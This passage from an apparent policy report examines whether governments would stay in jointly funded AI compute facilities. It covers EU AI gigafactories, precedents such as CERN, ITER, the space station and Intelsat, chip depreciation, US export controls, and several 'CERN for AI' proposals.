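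Users face fewer restrictions. The EU's share of computing time is open to users in countries associated with any of three EU programmes, including Horizon Europe. British researchers should therefore qualify, though Britain would have no vote on how a gigafactory runs unless it helped pay for it.

### From AI factories to gigafactories

An AI factory is a EuroHPC supercomputer adapted for AI, with staff who help companies and researchers use it. On 17 June 2024, EU governments gave EuroHPC the power to build AI factories, as Aletihad's *European Council adopts regulation on use of supercomputing in AI development* (2024) reported. By July 2026, EuroHPC was supporting 19 of them and 13 smaller branches, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026).

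The gigafactories are supposed to be several times larger, and private companies will pay for most of them. The 2026 regulation lets the EU pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. The participating states must at least match this, and the private consortium pays the rest, including all running costs. The EU and the states receive computing time in proportion to what they paid.

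The regulation offers two ways to provide the public money. EuroHPC can own part of the equipment for at least five years, or it can promise to buy computing time. The call for tenders, which opened in July 2026, uses the second, so Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money as guaranteed demand.

The gigafactories are a borderline case of shared compute. They differ from a company that merely sells time to several governments, which would not qualify, mainly because the governments buy together and keep some control. Representatives of the European Commission and the paying states must approve a change of ownership, a move of critical equipment out of the EU, a significant change of purpose, or any deal with foreign users that raises security concerns. They cannot run the data centre themselves.

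#### How much money is firm

| | Medium gigafactories | Large gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| AI chips in each | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money for each, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money for each, both phases | Up to €500 million | Up to €1 billion |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The headline figure for the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion, of which €10 billion would be public. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That is just enough for the first phase of all seven projects. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed.

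The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The Commission planned to open the call in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026), but the call opened on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November. In October EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders often wait until the last few days, so the lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline may not mean much.

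The next delay came in November, when EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium projects until February so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Under the regulation, states were supposed to make these commitments before the call opened. At the end of November, EuroHPC also extended the deadline for the large projects to give bidders longer to prepare, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

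Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports complaints from people involved in the bids that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also object that the public contribution covers the chips but not the buildings, staff or electricity. These bidders would benefit from better terms, but the unsettled EU budget does give them reason to hesitate.

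#### National projects with joint funding

Eighteen EU countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, have signed up to buy computing time jointly, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. But each country's commitment applies only to a gigafactory on its own territory. EuroHPC JU says in its answers to common questions that a country owes nothing if no winning gigafactory is there. The country may still choose to help pay for one elsewhere.

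This avoids the Austrian minister's objection to CERN, which was that the money went abroad. The scheme might therefore produce seven mainly national data centres with some EU money, rather than facilities that several governments depend on.

Two plans would be more international. Lithuania, Hungary, Croatia and Slovakia have declared that they are ready to use a gigafactory in Poland, according to an expert from the Polish data centre association quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI*, though this does not commit them to paying for it. The telecoms companies Telia and Nokia and three partners, including the British firm Nscale, propose to connect sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that they want to rely less on any single site. The result would be something between LUMI and the Grid. If one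 country withdrew, the others would still have working sites, though at least one site in such a project must be large enough to count as a gigafactory by itself.

### Staying in, by its three parts

| | Remaining a member | Paying | Doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Grid | Most members have stayed; Russia lost its place when its agreement with CERN expired | Each country funds its own centres, and its pledges are not binding | Every centre must keep working; two inactive members kept their membership for years |
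| EuroHPC | Membership has mostly grown; Switzerland dropped out over a dispute with the EU | Members commit much of the money when they buy a machine | Mostly the host's job |

A country contributes to WLCG by running a centre, so paying and doing the work are almost the same thing. A government can therefore let its contribution decline gradually, through unfilled jobs and old equipment, without ever deciding to leave. WLCG would notice, but it has no good way to force the country to improve.

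Once a EuroHPC member has paid for its share of a machine, it has less opportunity to let the others down, and it has lost most of its bargaining power, much as Russia had at European XFEL. This suits the other members, but each member has to trust the host a lot at the start. Belgium could reasonably trust Finland, since both are in the EU and subject to the same courts. A consortium that included the United States, India and the Gulf states would lack that advantage.

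EuroHPC has also faced little political conflict so far. Russia was never a member, and no government has tried to pull out of a large machine partway through its operation. LUMI shows that 11 countries can buy a computer together and divide its time fairly, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do in a serious dispute.

### How far this is from a frontier AI cluster

The largest machine in an AI factory has about 25,000 advanced AI chips, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). LUMI has about 12,000 older ones. Amazon announced in October 2025 that it was running nearly 500,000 of its own chips, across several sites, for the AI company Anthropic. Amazon's chips are slower than Nvidia's best, so the chip counts somewhat exaggerate the gap, but companies have had another year to build since that announcement.

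The seven gigafactories together would have at least 600,000 chips, in at least seven countries. In its first phase, a large gigafactory would need no more than twice as many chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. That would be roughly 50,000 chips. The first phase is due to start within 18 months of the selection, so probably in the second half of 2028. The 100,000 chips come in the second phase, for which the EU has not yet secured the money.

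The Grid is harder to compare because most of its processors are ordinary ones, poorly suited to training large models. Electricity gives a rough comparison. The British Tier 1 centre's computers drew 581 kilowatts at their peak in 2011. Stargate Norway, a private AI data centre that Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker are developing in Narvik, should have 230 megawatts, about 400 times as much.

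The difference in cost matters more for whether members would stay. Finland's quarter of LUMI cost about €50 million. The Commission estimates that a gigafactory would cost €4 billion to €5 billion or more, so a quarter of one would cost at least €1 billion. Governments have shared computers when each member's share cost tens of millions of euros, but they have not yet had to renew such a commitment at 20 times the cost.

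## Whether the lessons carry over to AI compute

People who cite the space station, CERN and ITER in support of shared compute usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Members stayed in these facilities because each one was unique, costly to replace, slow to build and hard to run alone.
2. Shared compute would have these features too, or its designers could give it them.
3. So members would stay in a shared compute facility.

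In a 2023 project for a course on AI governance, Wright warned that the comparison with CERN can make people wrongly think they know how to set up an international organisation for AI. The second premise has most of the problems, but the first is also weaker than it looks.

### Did these features keep members in?

A facility's uniqueness gives a government a reason to stay only if the government wants what the facility produces. Austria's science minister proposed leaving CERN in 2009, when its new collider had no equal, because the minister preferred research grants. Britain chose not to return to ITER, although there is no other reactor like it, because the government preferred its own fusion programme. High cost and slow construction did not save Gateway, and they seem to discourage governments from leaving only once a facility works.

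Making a facility hard for any partner to run alone has a better record of keeping partners in it. Neither the United States nor Russia has left the International Space Station, while the countries that left CERN and ITER were ones the other members could do without. But the station is only one case, and Russia may have stayed partly because it had no other station to go to.

Members of a jointly owned science facility tend to stay when they want what it produces, cannot get it elsewhere, and would stop it from working if they left. Many governments want compute, but the other two conditions are harder to meet with a data centre.

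### How long AI chips stay useful

The oldest modules of the space station have been in orbit for 28 years, and CERN's collider is due to run until it is 33. AI chips have much shorter lives, though estimates vary. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), puts their useful life at one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google architect who thought that chips under a normal load would last one or two years, and three at most. SpaceDaily reports that Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, defends the industry's estimate of four to six years. The same article cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9 percent. At that rate, about three quarters of the chips would still work after three years and more than half after six, so the architect was probably too pessimistic about wear.

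Competition from newer chips matters more. Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as its older H100. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that an old chip is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output.

Investors disagree about how long AI chips last. Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, thinks the big technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025), while the research firm Alpine Macro thinks such fears are overstated. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) also argues for longer lives. The shortage of chips in 2026 supports the more optimistic view, since customers who can't get new chips will pay for old ones.

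The disagreement over how long AI chips last matters little for a treaty. Even six years is less than half the delay to ITER's first experiments, and the members of a 35-year treaty like ITER's would have to replace the chips at least five times.

Each replacement would be expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre, about as large as the biggest ones today, costs $8.5 billion a year when the purchase price is spread over the life of the buildings and equipment. That is more than five times the combined annual contributions of CERN's members. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost at $38 billion.

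The facility's share of the world's AI compute would also shrink. That total has more than tripled each year since 2022 and now equals the computing power of 17.1 million H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If that growth continued, a cluster of fixed size that started with 1 percent of the total would have about 0.03 percent three years later. Growth may be slower now, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the cluster's share would fall to about 0.06 percent over the same period.

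A given level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 a year on another. Even at the slower rate, work that costs €1 billion today would cost roughly €10 million in four years. The shared facility would get some of this benefit, because better models can get more out of old chips. But even if its computers did more useful work every year, members might have less reason to stay, because they could buy the same work cheaply elsewhere.

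The chips are what Williamson calls a hostage, an asset that a member forfeits by leaving, but they lose value every year. A government might stay in the first year, when leaving would mean giving up billions of dollars' worth of new hardware, and leave in the fourth, just before the next bill is due.

### Private companies as an alternative

Companies own most AI compute and rent out a lot of it, whereas nobody rents out particle colliders. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

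A government that left a shared facility could therefore rent a replacement, if it had the money and the companies had chips to spare. It could also build one. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, whereas ITER's members have been working on their reactor for 19 years.

These alternatives are much better for some countries than for others. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. For the United States, a shared facility would be one more large data centre. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a year of spending at that rate would pay for a one-gigawatt site. France or Brazil would probably have to rent from American companies, and avoiding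 that reliance is one of the main reasons to share compute.

The argument from precedent has a serious problem because the United States, which would do the most damage by breaking its promises, has the least to lose by leaving a shared compute project. The countries that would lose the most by leaving have few chips to withdraw.

### Taking a cluster apart

If a member withdrew a fifth of the chips from a shared cluster, the rest would usually keep working, with less capacity, whereas the space station could not operate without its engines, even if four fifths of its parts remained.

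Training a large model is the main exception, but it may become easier to divide. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects the largest clusters to span several data centres, possibly in different places, though it says running them will require new techniques. American export rules already treat "linked data centers" that share computing work as a single facility.

A cluster that members can divide, like the Grid, survives a departure, but leaving is also easier if each member owns its chips. If the members own the chips in common, a departing member takes nothing, which deters leaving more effectively, but the members then have to trust whoever runs the building.

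### Who can cut off access

Members would use a shared data centre over a network, and its operator could close a member's account in minutes. CERN took more than two years to end its cooperation with Russia, partly because the experiments had work to hand over. A data centre would have little such work, so a member could lose access as completely as Russia's researchers did at European XFEL, and much faster.

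Parties other than the operator also have this power. The host government could seize the building or cut off its electricity. The company that maintains the chips' software could withdraw support. The country whose technology is in the chips could forbid certain uses of them by law, as the United States now does.

#### American export controls

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026). Chinese companies have partly got round the ban. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Other companies rent chips in third countries. The Institute for Progress thinks such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's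 remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this kind of renting. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give large-scale access to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places. The threshold is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is 1 percent of the chips in the smallest gigafactory the EU plans, and the limit would be lower for newer, faster chips.

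The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If a foreign data centre begins to give such access, its owner or operator must get American authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already give such access have 90 days to get a licence. The department will judge applications case by case, but the rule leaves open what happens to a data centre that applies but doesn't get a licence in time, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

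At CERN and ITER, only existing members can block a newcomer. But suppose Japan, India and Brazil built a shared facility with Nvidia chips and later admitted China. They would need American permission to give Chinese companies more than a very small share of the computing time, even if the United States had never joined or paid anything.

The rule treats other potential members differently from one another. Suppliers now need licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there that meet reporting requirements. About 45 countries now face such restrictions. The United Arab Emirates is one of them, but the United States presumes it will approve most applications for chips going there.

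American policy has also been unstable. The new rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. That rule sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Negotiators who started work on a treaty in early 2025 would have had to rethink it within two years. The new rule is itself interim and is open for comment until January 2027.

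#### Chinese export controls

China also restricts exports of some AI technologies. In 2020 it added several to its catalogue of restricted exports, including algorithms that recommend content to individual users. If China restricted a model that a shared facility wanted to run on American chips, the facility might need permission from both governments.

### Peaceful use, publication and secrecy

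Governments also want AI for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The treaties behind the three science facilities have different rules on military use and secrecy.

| | Military use | Publication and secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | No work for military requirements | Results must be public; members may withhold information if sharing it would harm their security |
| ITER | Anything the project generates or supplies is for peaceful use only; members may use their own separately developed technology as they like | Results become public after a delay for protecting inventions; no member has to break its export laws |
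| ISS | Peaceful use only; the partner that supplies an element judges whether a use of it is peaceful | Partners can restrict the use of sensitive data; classified data moves only if both sides agree |

#### CERN's rule

Article II of CERN's convention requires the laboratory to publish its results. Members give up little by this, because few people outside physics have a use for the results. The same rule would suit a laboratory for AI safety research that wants other developers to adopt its methods. But if a shared facility published the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), any army or criminal group with enough chips could run it. Members would also have less reason to stay, since they could still download the model after leaving.

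The ban on military work is hard to apply to training a general-purpose model. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help both to repair systems and to attack them. Members could agree not to run military jobs on the shared chips, but they could still use a published model for military work at home.

#### ITER's rule

Article 20 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* looks more suitable, because it restricts only what members share. China and the United States can both take part without promising anything about their separate fusion research. A similar clause would let governments with military AI programmes join a civilian facility.

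The difficulty is the clause that defers to national export laws. At ITER, members can still deliver most of what the project needs under those laws. In a shared data centre, the chips are both the main contribution and the main target of export controls. A government that wanted to stop supplying them could change its own law and claim to be keeping to the treaty. However, the United States would probably refuse to sign without such a clause, and the Space Station Agreement has one too.

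#### The space station's rule

Article 9 of the Space Station Agreement, published by the Government of Canada, lets each partner decide whether a use of the elements it supplies is "peaceful", so the partners do not need to agree on what the word means. In a shared data centre with separate ownership, each country could likewise decide which uses of its own racks of chips are peaceful. The others might dislike some of those uses, but they would not be responsible for them.

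This could work for a facility where each country runs its own models. It would not be enough for a model that members had trained together, because any member could copy the model onto a national computer and use it without asking the others.

Article 19 of the Agreement deals with a similar problem for technical data. A partner can mark data as export-controlled or proprietary, and the recipient may use it only for agreed purposes. Those duties continue after a country withdraws, unless a withdrawal agreement changes them. The same rule would be sensible for model weights, but the other members would have no way to get the weights back from a former partner or check what it did with them.

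Some researchers hope to make such promises easier to check. Inspectors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with undeclared training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the inspector would learn nothing about the content of the work. But this scheme is only a proposal, and it would not detect a stolen model running on chips it didn't cover. Even with this addition, none of the three treaties would be an adequate basis for jointly training a frontier model that members wanted to keep secret.

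### Could designers make members need the facility?

Supporters of shared compute can reply that chips are only part of it, and that its designers could make leaving harder. Of the four main ways they might do this, scarce chips and shared electricity supplies have the best evidence, joint upgrades have mixed evidence, and split control has almost none.

#### Scarce chips

Chips are hard to get for countries other than the United States and China. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, reports that chip production now limits the construction of AI data centres and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to add. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Chinese suppliers cannot fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Belfield argues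 that access to scarce chips would be a key incentive for countries to join a shared project.

The chip shortage gives countries a good reason to join a shared facility, and probably to stay while the shortage lasts. It does not give the United States a reason to stay, because the United States can get chips without partners. The United States can also supply other countries directly, as its dealings with the Emirates show, and a country with a good bilateral deal has less need for a shared facility.

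Because the chips are scarce, the host is also tempted to keep them for itself, which makes them a poor hostage in Williamson's sense. Belfield accepts that his case would be much weaker if companies learned to train large models across scattered sites, or if better algorithms meant they needed far fewer chips.

#### A shared electricity supply

Power stations and grid connections may tie members together for longer than chips can. They last for decades and can serve several generations of chips, so they would keep more of the value that members would lose by leaving.

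AI data centres are hard to replace quickly. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how soon a data centre can get power affects its return more than energy costs or tax incentives do. American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of American generating capacity, but 25 percent of Japan's, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Few countries could match the American build-out at home, though many could power a single large site.

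The evidence shows that electricity is scarce, but not that sharing it would keep governments in a partnership. If a host's partners left, the host could sell the power to other customers. The arrangement might work better if one country supplied the electricity and another housed the chips, because each would need the other. That would be closer to how the space station's partners depend on each other to operate it, but it would also let the supplier threaten to turn off the power.

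#### Repeated joint upgrades

If chips need replacing every few years, members could agree in advance to replace them together. CERN is the best precedent because its convention lists successive machines as separate programmes, which members approve one at a time. Members can also drop the original accelerators from the basic programme once their successor is running, unless a state participating in those accelerators objects. This has let members renew the laboratory for decades without negotiating a new treaty each time.

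The Space Station Agreement is a weaker model. Under Article 14, partners have no obligation to take part in an upgrade and no right to a share in one, and additions need an agreement with the United States. LUMI, the most relevant computing example, is also discouraging, since only six of its 11 countries joined the consortium for its successor.

A shared facility could try replacing a quarter of its chips every year instead of all of them every four years. A departing member would then always lose access to some new hardware, and no single purchase would be large enough to make members reconsider the whole arrangement. This design has no track record among governments. It would also mean asking each legislature for money every year, which gives opponents more chances to stop it.

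#### Split control of keys and essential services

The most ambitious idea is to make members depend on one another to run the computers, as they do to run the space station. Members could encrypt a model and divide the key, so that a set number of them would have to combine their parts before anyone could use the model. They could also divide essential services, with one country running the network and another maintaining the cooling, for example.

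Splitting a key is an established technique, but governments have not tested it to hold a shared AI facility together. It protects the model better than it protects the chips, because a host could erase everything on them and run its own software. To prevent that, the chips would have to stop working without regular permission from several members. Belfield suggests adding security features to chips, which could help, but manufacturers would have to build in the permission locks and governments would have to trust those locks.

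Essential services are easier to divide but also easier to replace. A host could probably hire new network engineers within weeks, but the United States still has no full substitute for Russia's engines after more than 25 years.

Deciding how many members' permission the system should require would also be difficult. If it required permission from all of them, any government could shut the facility down during an unrelated dispute, but a majority rule would let the others carry on without a member that left.

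## Proposals for a multinational AI facility, and what their terms would do

Researchers and think tanks have drafted several plans for a computing facility that governments would pay for and control together. The plans differ on who should join, where the chips should go and whether the United States should be in charge. Most have no terms for a member that wants to leave, but their other terms, such as where the chips are and when members pay for them, would affect how much a government lost by leaving.

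### Four plans

The most detailed European plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate that the laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, which they consider too much for any single European government or company. Researchers would work in one "talent hub", and one to five separate compute hubs would house the chips. The laboratory's main job would be to make general-purpose AI trustworthy.

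*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then designed the institution as a joint undertaking, the same kind of EU body as EuroHPC. The founding members would be EU countries, other European countries including Britain and Switzerland, and Canada. Each member would send a political representative to the board, and its votes could depend partly on how much it had invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Other countries could pay less for a lower tier of membership that excluded them from sensitive work.

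About €25 billion of the money would go on data centres. Petropoulos and colleagues assume that AI chips last four years on average, so the first replacement bill would arrive soon after the initial funding ran out. They recognise that members would need to commit for longer, and believe that CERN requires a commitment of at least seven years, but CERN's seven-year bar on leaving expired in 1961. Under the plan, a member guilty of misconduct could lose its vote for a time, then its access to sensitive technology and finally its membership. The plan's chapters on governance, membership, funding and law set no terms for a member that wants to leave.

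Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and have access in three tiers. The clusters would be in the United States, and the American government would make the decisions after informing or consulting the others. He thinks formal voting would risk deadlock or the allies outvoting the United States. Allies could object and "could always withdraw participation".

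The partners would start with a pilot cluster and decide every one to two years whether to build a bigger one. The older chips could then go to approved companies or agencies in the member countries. Belfield expects a leading cluster in 2030 to require a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes a more gradual approach in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”*. Countries and companies would first develop secure chips and data centres, then pool their safety research, and only then combine their resources to build more capable models. Ideally the United States would lead, and he hopes every country, including China, would eventually take part. One company might contribute 1 percent of its compute, then raise that to 3 percent after a second company matched it. Some promises could take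 effect only once enough others had made them.

Letting a company add its compute a little at a time makes joining less risky, but the company could probably withdraw it the same way. Brundage leaves open who would own the project, how members would vote and what it would cost. He asks how members could wind it down gracefully if it became an ineffective bureaucracy, but gives no terms for that or for a single member's departure.

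The fourth plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty. It describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

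The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Countries that followed the rules without joining would receive 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other governments and to companies, though companies would have no votes. The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Releasing a model or amending the treaty would need two thirds of the votes. The nine founders' combined 67 percent would be just enough if everyone voted.

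The draft treaty has no article on leaving. Members would promise not to train models above a certain size without the project's permission. If a country left and trained such a model anyway, it would lose its "good standing", and the members would cut it off from AI-related trade. That might deter New Zealand, but it is hard to imagine the other members enforcing it against the United States, whose companies design most of their chips.

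| | Petropoulos and colleagues | Belfield | Brundage | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | EU joint undertaking | Public-private partnership | Left open | New international organisation with shareholders |
| Members | European countries and Canada | United States, allies and companies | A small coalition at first, in time all countries | United States and eight allies; others can buy shares |
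| Cost | €30–35 billion over three years | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, in stages | Left open | No fixed budget; a single training run could cost $1 trillion by 2030 |
| Site | One talent hub, one to five compute hubs | United States | One or more secure data centres | Half the compute in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Votes | Partly weighted by investment | United States decides | Left open | United States has 52 percent; major decisions need two thirds |
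| Leaving | Rules for expulsion only | Allies can withdraw | No terms | No terms |

### Intelsat as a model

Forethought calls its project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a useful addition to the usual comparisons with CERN and the Manhattan Project, because satellite communications were commercially valuable as well as strategically important. Intelsat's members invested capital, earned a return on it and paid for the service they used.

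The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964, two years after Congress passed a law calling for such a system. They moved quickly partly because they signed an interim agreement and left the harder questions for later. Votes depended on expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1 percent, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions also needed 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent between them, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the 12.5 percent requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed within 60 days.

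The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969. Negotiations for a permanent agreement began that year, as the United States had promised. The new terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent. Comsat, the American company that had managed the network, lost that role after a transition period.

The United States gave up majority control of a working satellite system on roughly the timetable it had agreed, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that a lead partner will break its promises. However, everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was trading away influence it expected to lose anyway. Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to make this trade if its lead in AI were growing. Forethought's draft treaty would put off the permanent terms until five years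 after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that came first. By then the United States might have little reason to concede anything.

How Intelsat ended may matter more to a shared compute project than its main text on governance. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade before domestic and regional satellites, and then fibre-optic cables, began to compete with it. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American government's reason for supporting it, and its members privatised it in 2001. Unlike Intelsat, a shared data centre would face private competitors from the start.

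### Plans led by middle powers

Other recent proposals are for countries that want to depend less on both the United States and China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls these countries "bridge powers" and proposes that they pool compute, researchers and specialised data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote it, according to Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

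It also argues that these countries' existing, planned and readily available compute could probably produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more money. Using existing machines would save time. But if each country kept its own machines, countries could leave as easily as they can leave CERN's computing grid.

An article in the Taipei Times (2025) made a similar case for developing AI together, citing European governments that pooled their capital in the 1970s. In 2026 the disagreement has been over how much middle powers should attempt. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that a country that wants real independence has to compete at the frontier, and calls anything else "sovereignty theatre". He admits that middle powers are badly prepared for this and that even companies close to the frontier are struggling.

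RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that governments avoid this "scale trap" and instead buy AI systems together and share standards and verification methods. This would be much cheaper, but it would do little to keep a partner from leaving, since joint buyers can stop buying together.

Middle powers have also found it easier to join an American project than to start their own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in late June 2026 after initial opposition from France.

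The EU has taken smaller steps of its own. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) reports that in February 2026 it opened a competition that will fund one project to train a frontier model. The winner can use up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to FCT's *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge para reforçar a liderança europeia*. The winner will not own any of that capacity. Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* suggests bringing Canadian, Swiss and British partners into a related Commission scheme.

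### Objections and replies

#### A distraction from binding limits

Some AI safety advocates think a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. They argue that the world mainly lacks the political will to enforce limits on dangerous AI, and that more research will not create it. Governments might realistically build a new laboratory a few generations behind the leading companies, but this would not change what those companies do. A version that merged the companies' projects and paused everything else could make AI much safer, but neither governments nor companies seem likely to accept it. These critics would rather have governments agree on binding limits first and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

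Chatham House raises a milder version of this worry, that a laboratory focused on technical fixes could draw attention away from regulation, accountability and public debate. Such a laboratory would also probably lack the most capable models, so it would depend on companies to share information about theirs.

The proposers reply that governments can do both. Belfield proposes his partnership alongside domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections. Forethought's draft treaty would itself limit training by requiring permission for any run of more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations. Brundage argues that a joint project with a large lead could slow down when it ran into safety problems, whereas competing companies cannot.

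These replies work better for the American-led plans than for the European one. A European laboratory could do useful safety research, but it would have no control over what American companies train. The American-led plans would provide that control, but they are the least likely to happen. Forethought suggests that allies could push the United States to join by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, but concedes that many such demands are very unlikely today. It expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe that AGI is near.

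*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a different way to share control, in which private companies would develop AGI under government rules and investors around the world would buy shares in them. This would be easier to set up than a new treaty organisation. But a government that owned shares could sell them at any time, and the host government could still seize a company, although the proposal aims to reduce that risk.

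#### CERN's name without its treaty

Hoos and Irgens, who lead Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a CERN for AI but accuse the European Commission of misusing the name. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The EU then described its planned AI gigafactories as inspired by "the ambition that underlies CERN" (AIwire, 2025). Hoos and Irgens object that the real CERN has a binding treaty, stable public funding, one main site and independence from both industry and the Commission.

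They have a good case, given the role of private companies in the gigafactories. Another EU scheme, the research institute RAISE, has no single site and €107 million in funding, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. That funding is less than a tenth of what CERN's members contribute in a year.

Petropoulos and colleagues also want something much larger than the Commission's schemes, but they reject a treaty because it would take too long. EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. CERN took about four and a half years to get from the first speech to full ratification, according to Seifert, who supports the European plan. AI chips could wear out or become obsolete in that time.

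The faster legal form is riskier for members outside the EU. They would probably join through their links to EU research programmes, so they could lose their place over an unrelated dispute with the EU, as Switzerland did in EuroHPC. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be taking that risk with a much larger investment. Governments could reduce the risk by starting under EU law and negotiating a treaty while the first chips were running, much as Intelsat's members began with an interim agreement.

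### What leaving would cost: an example

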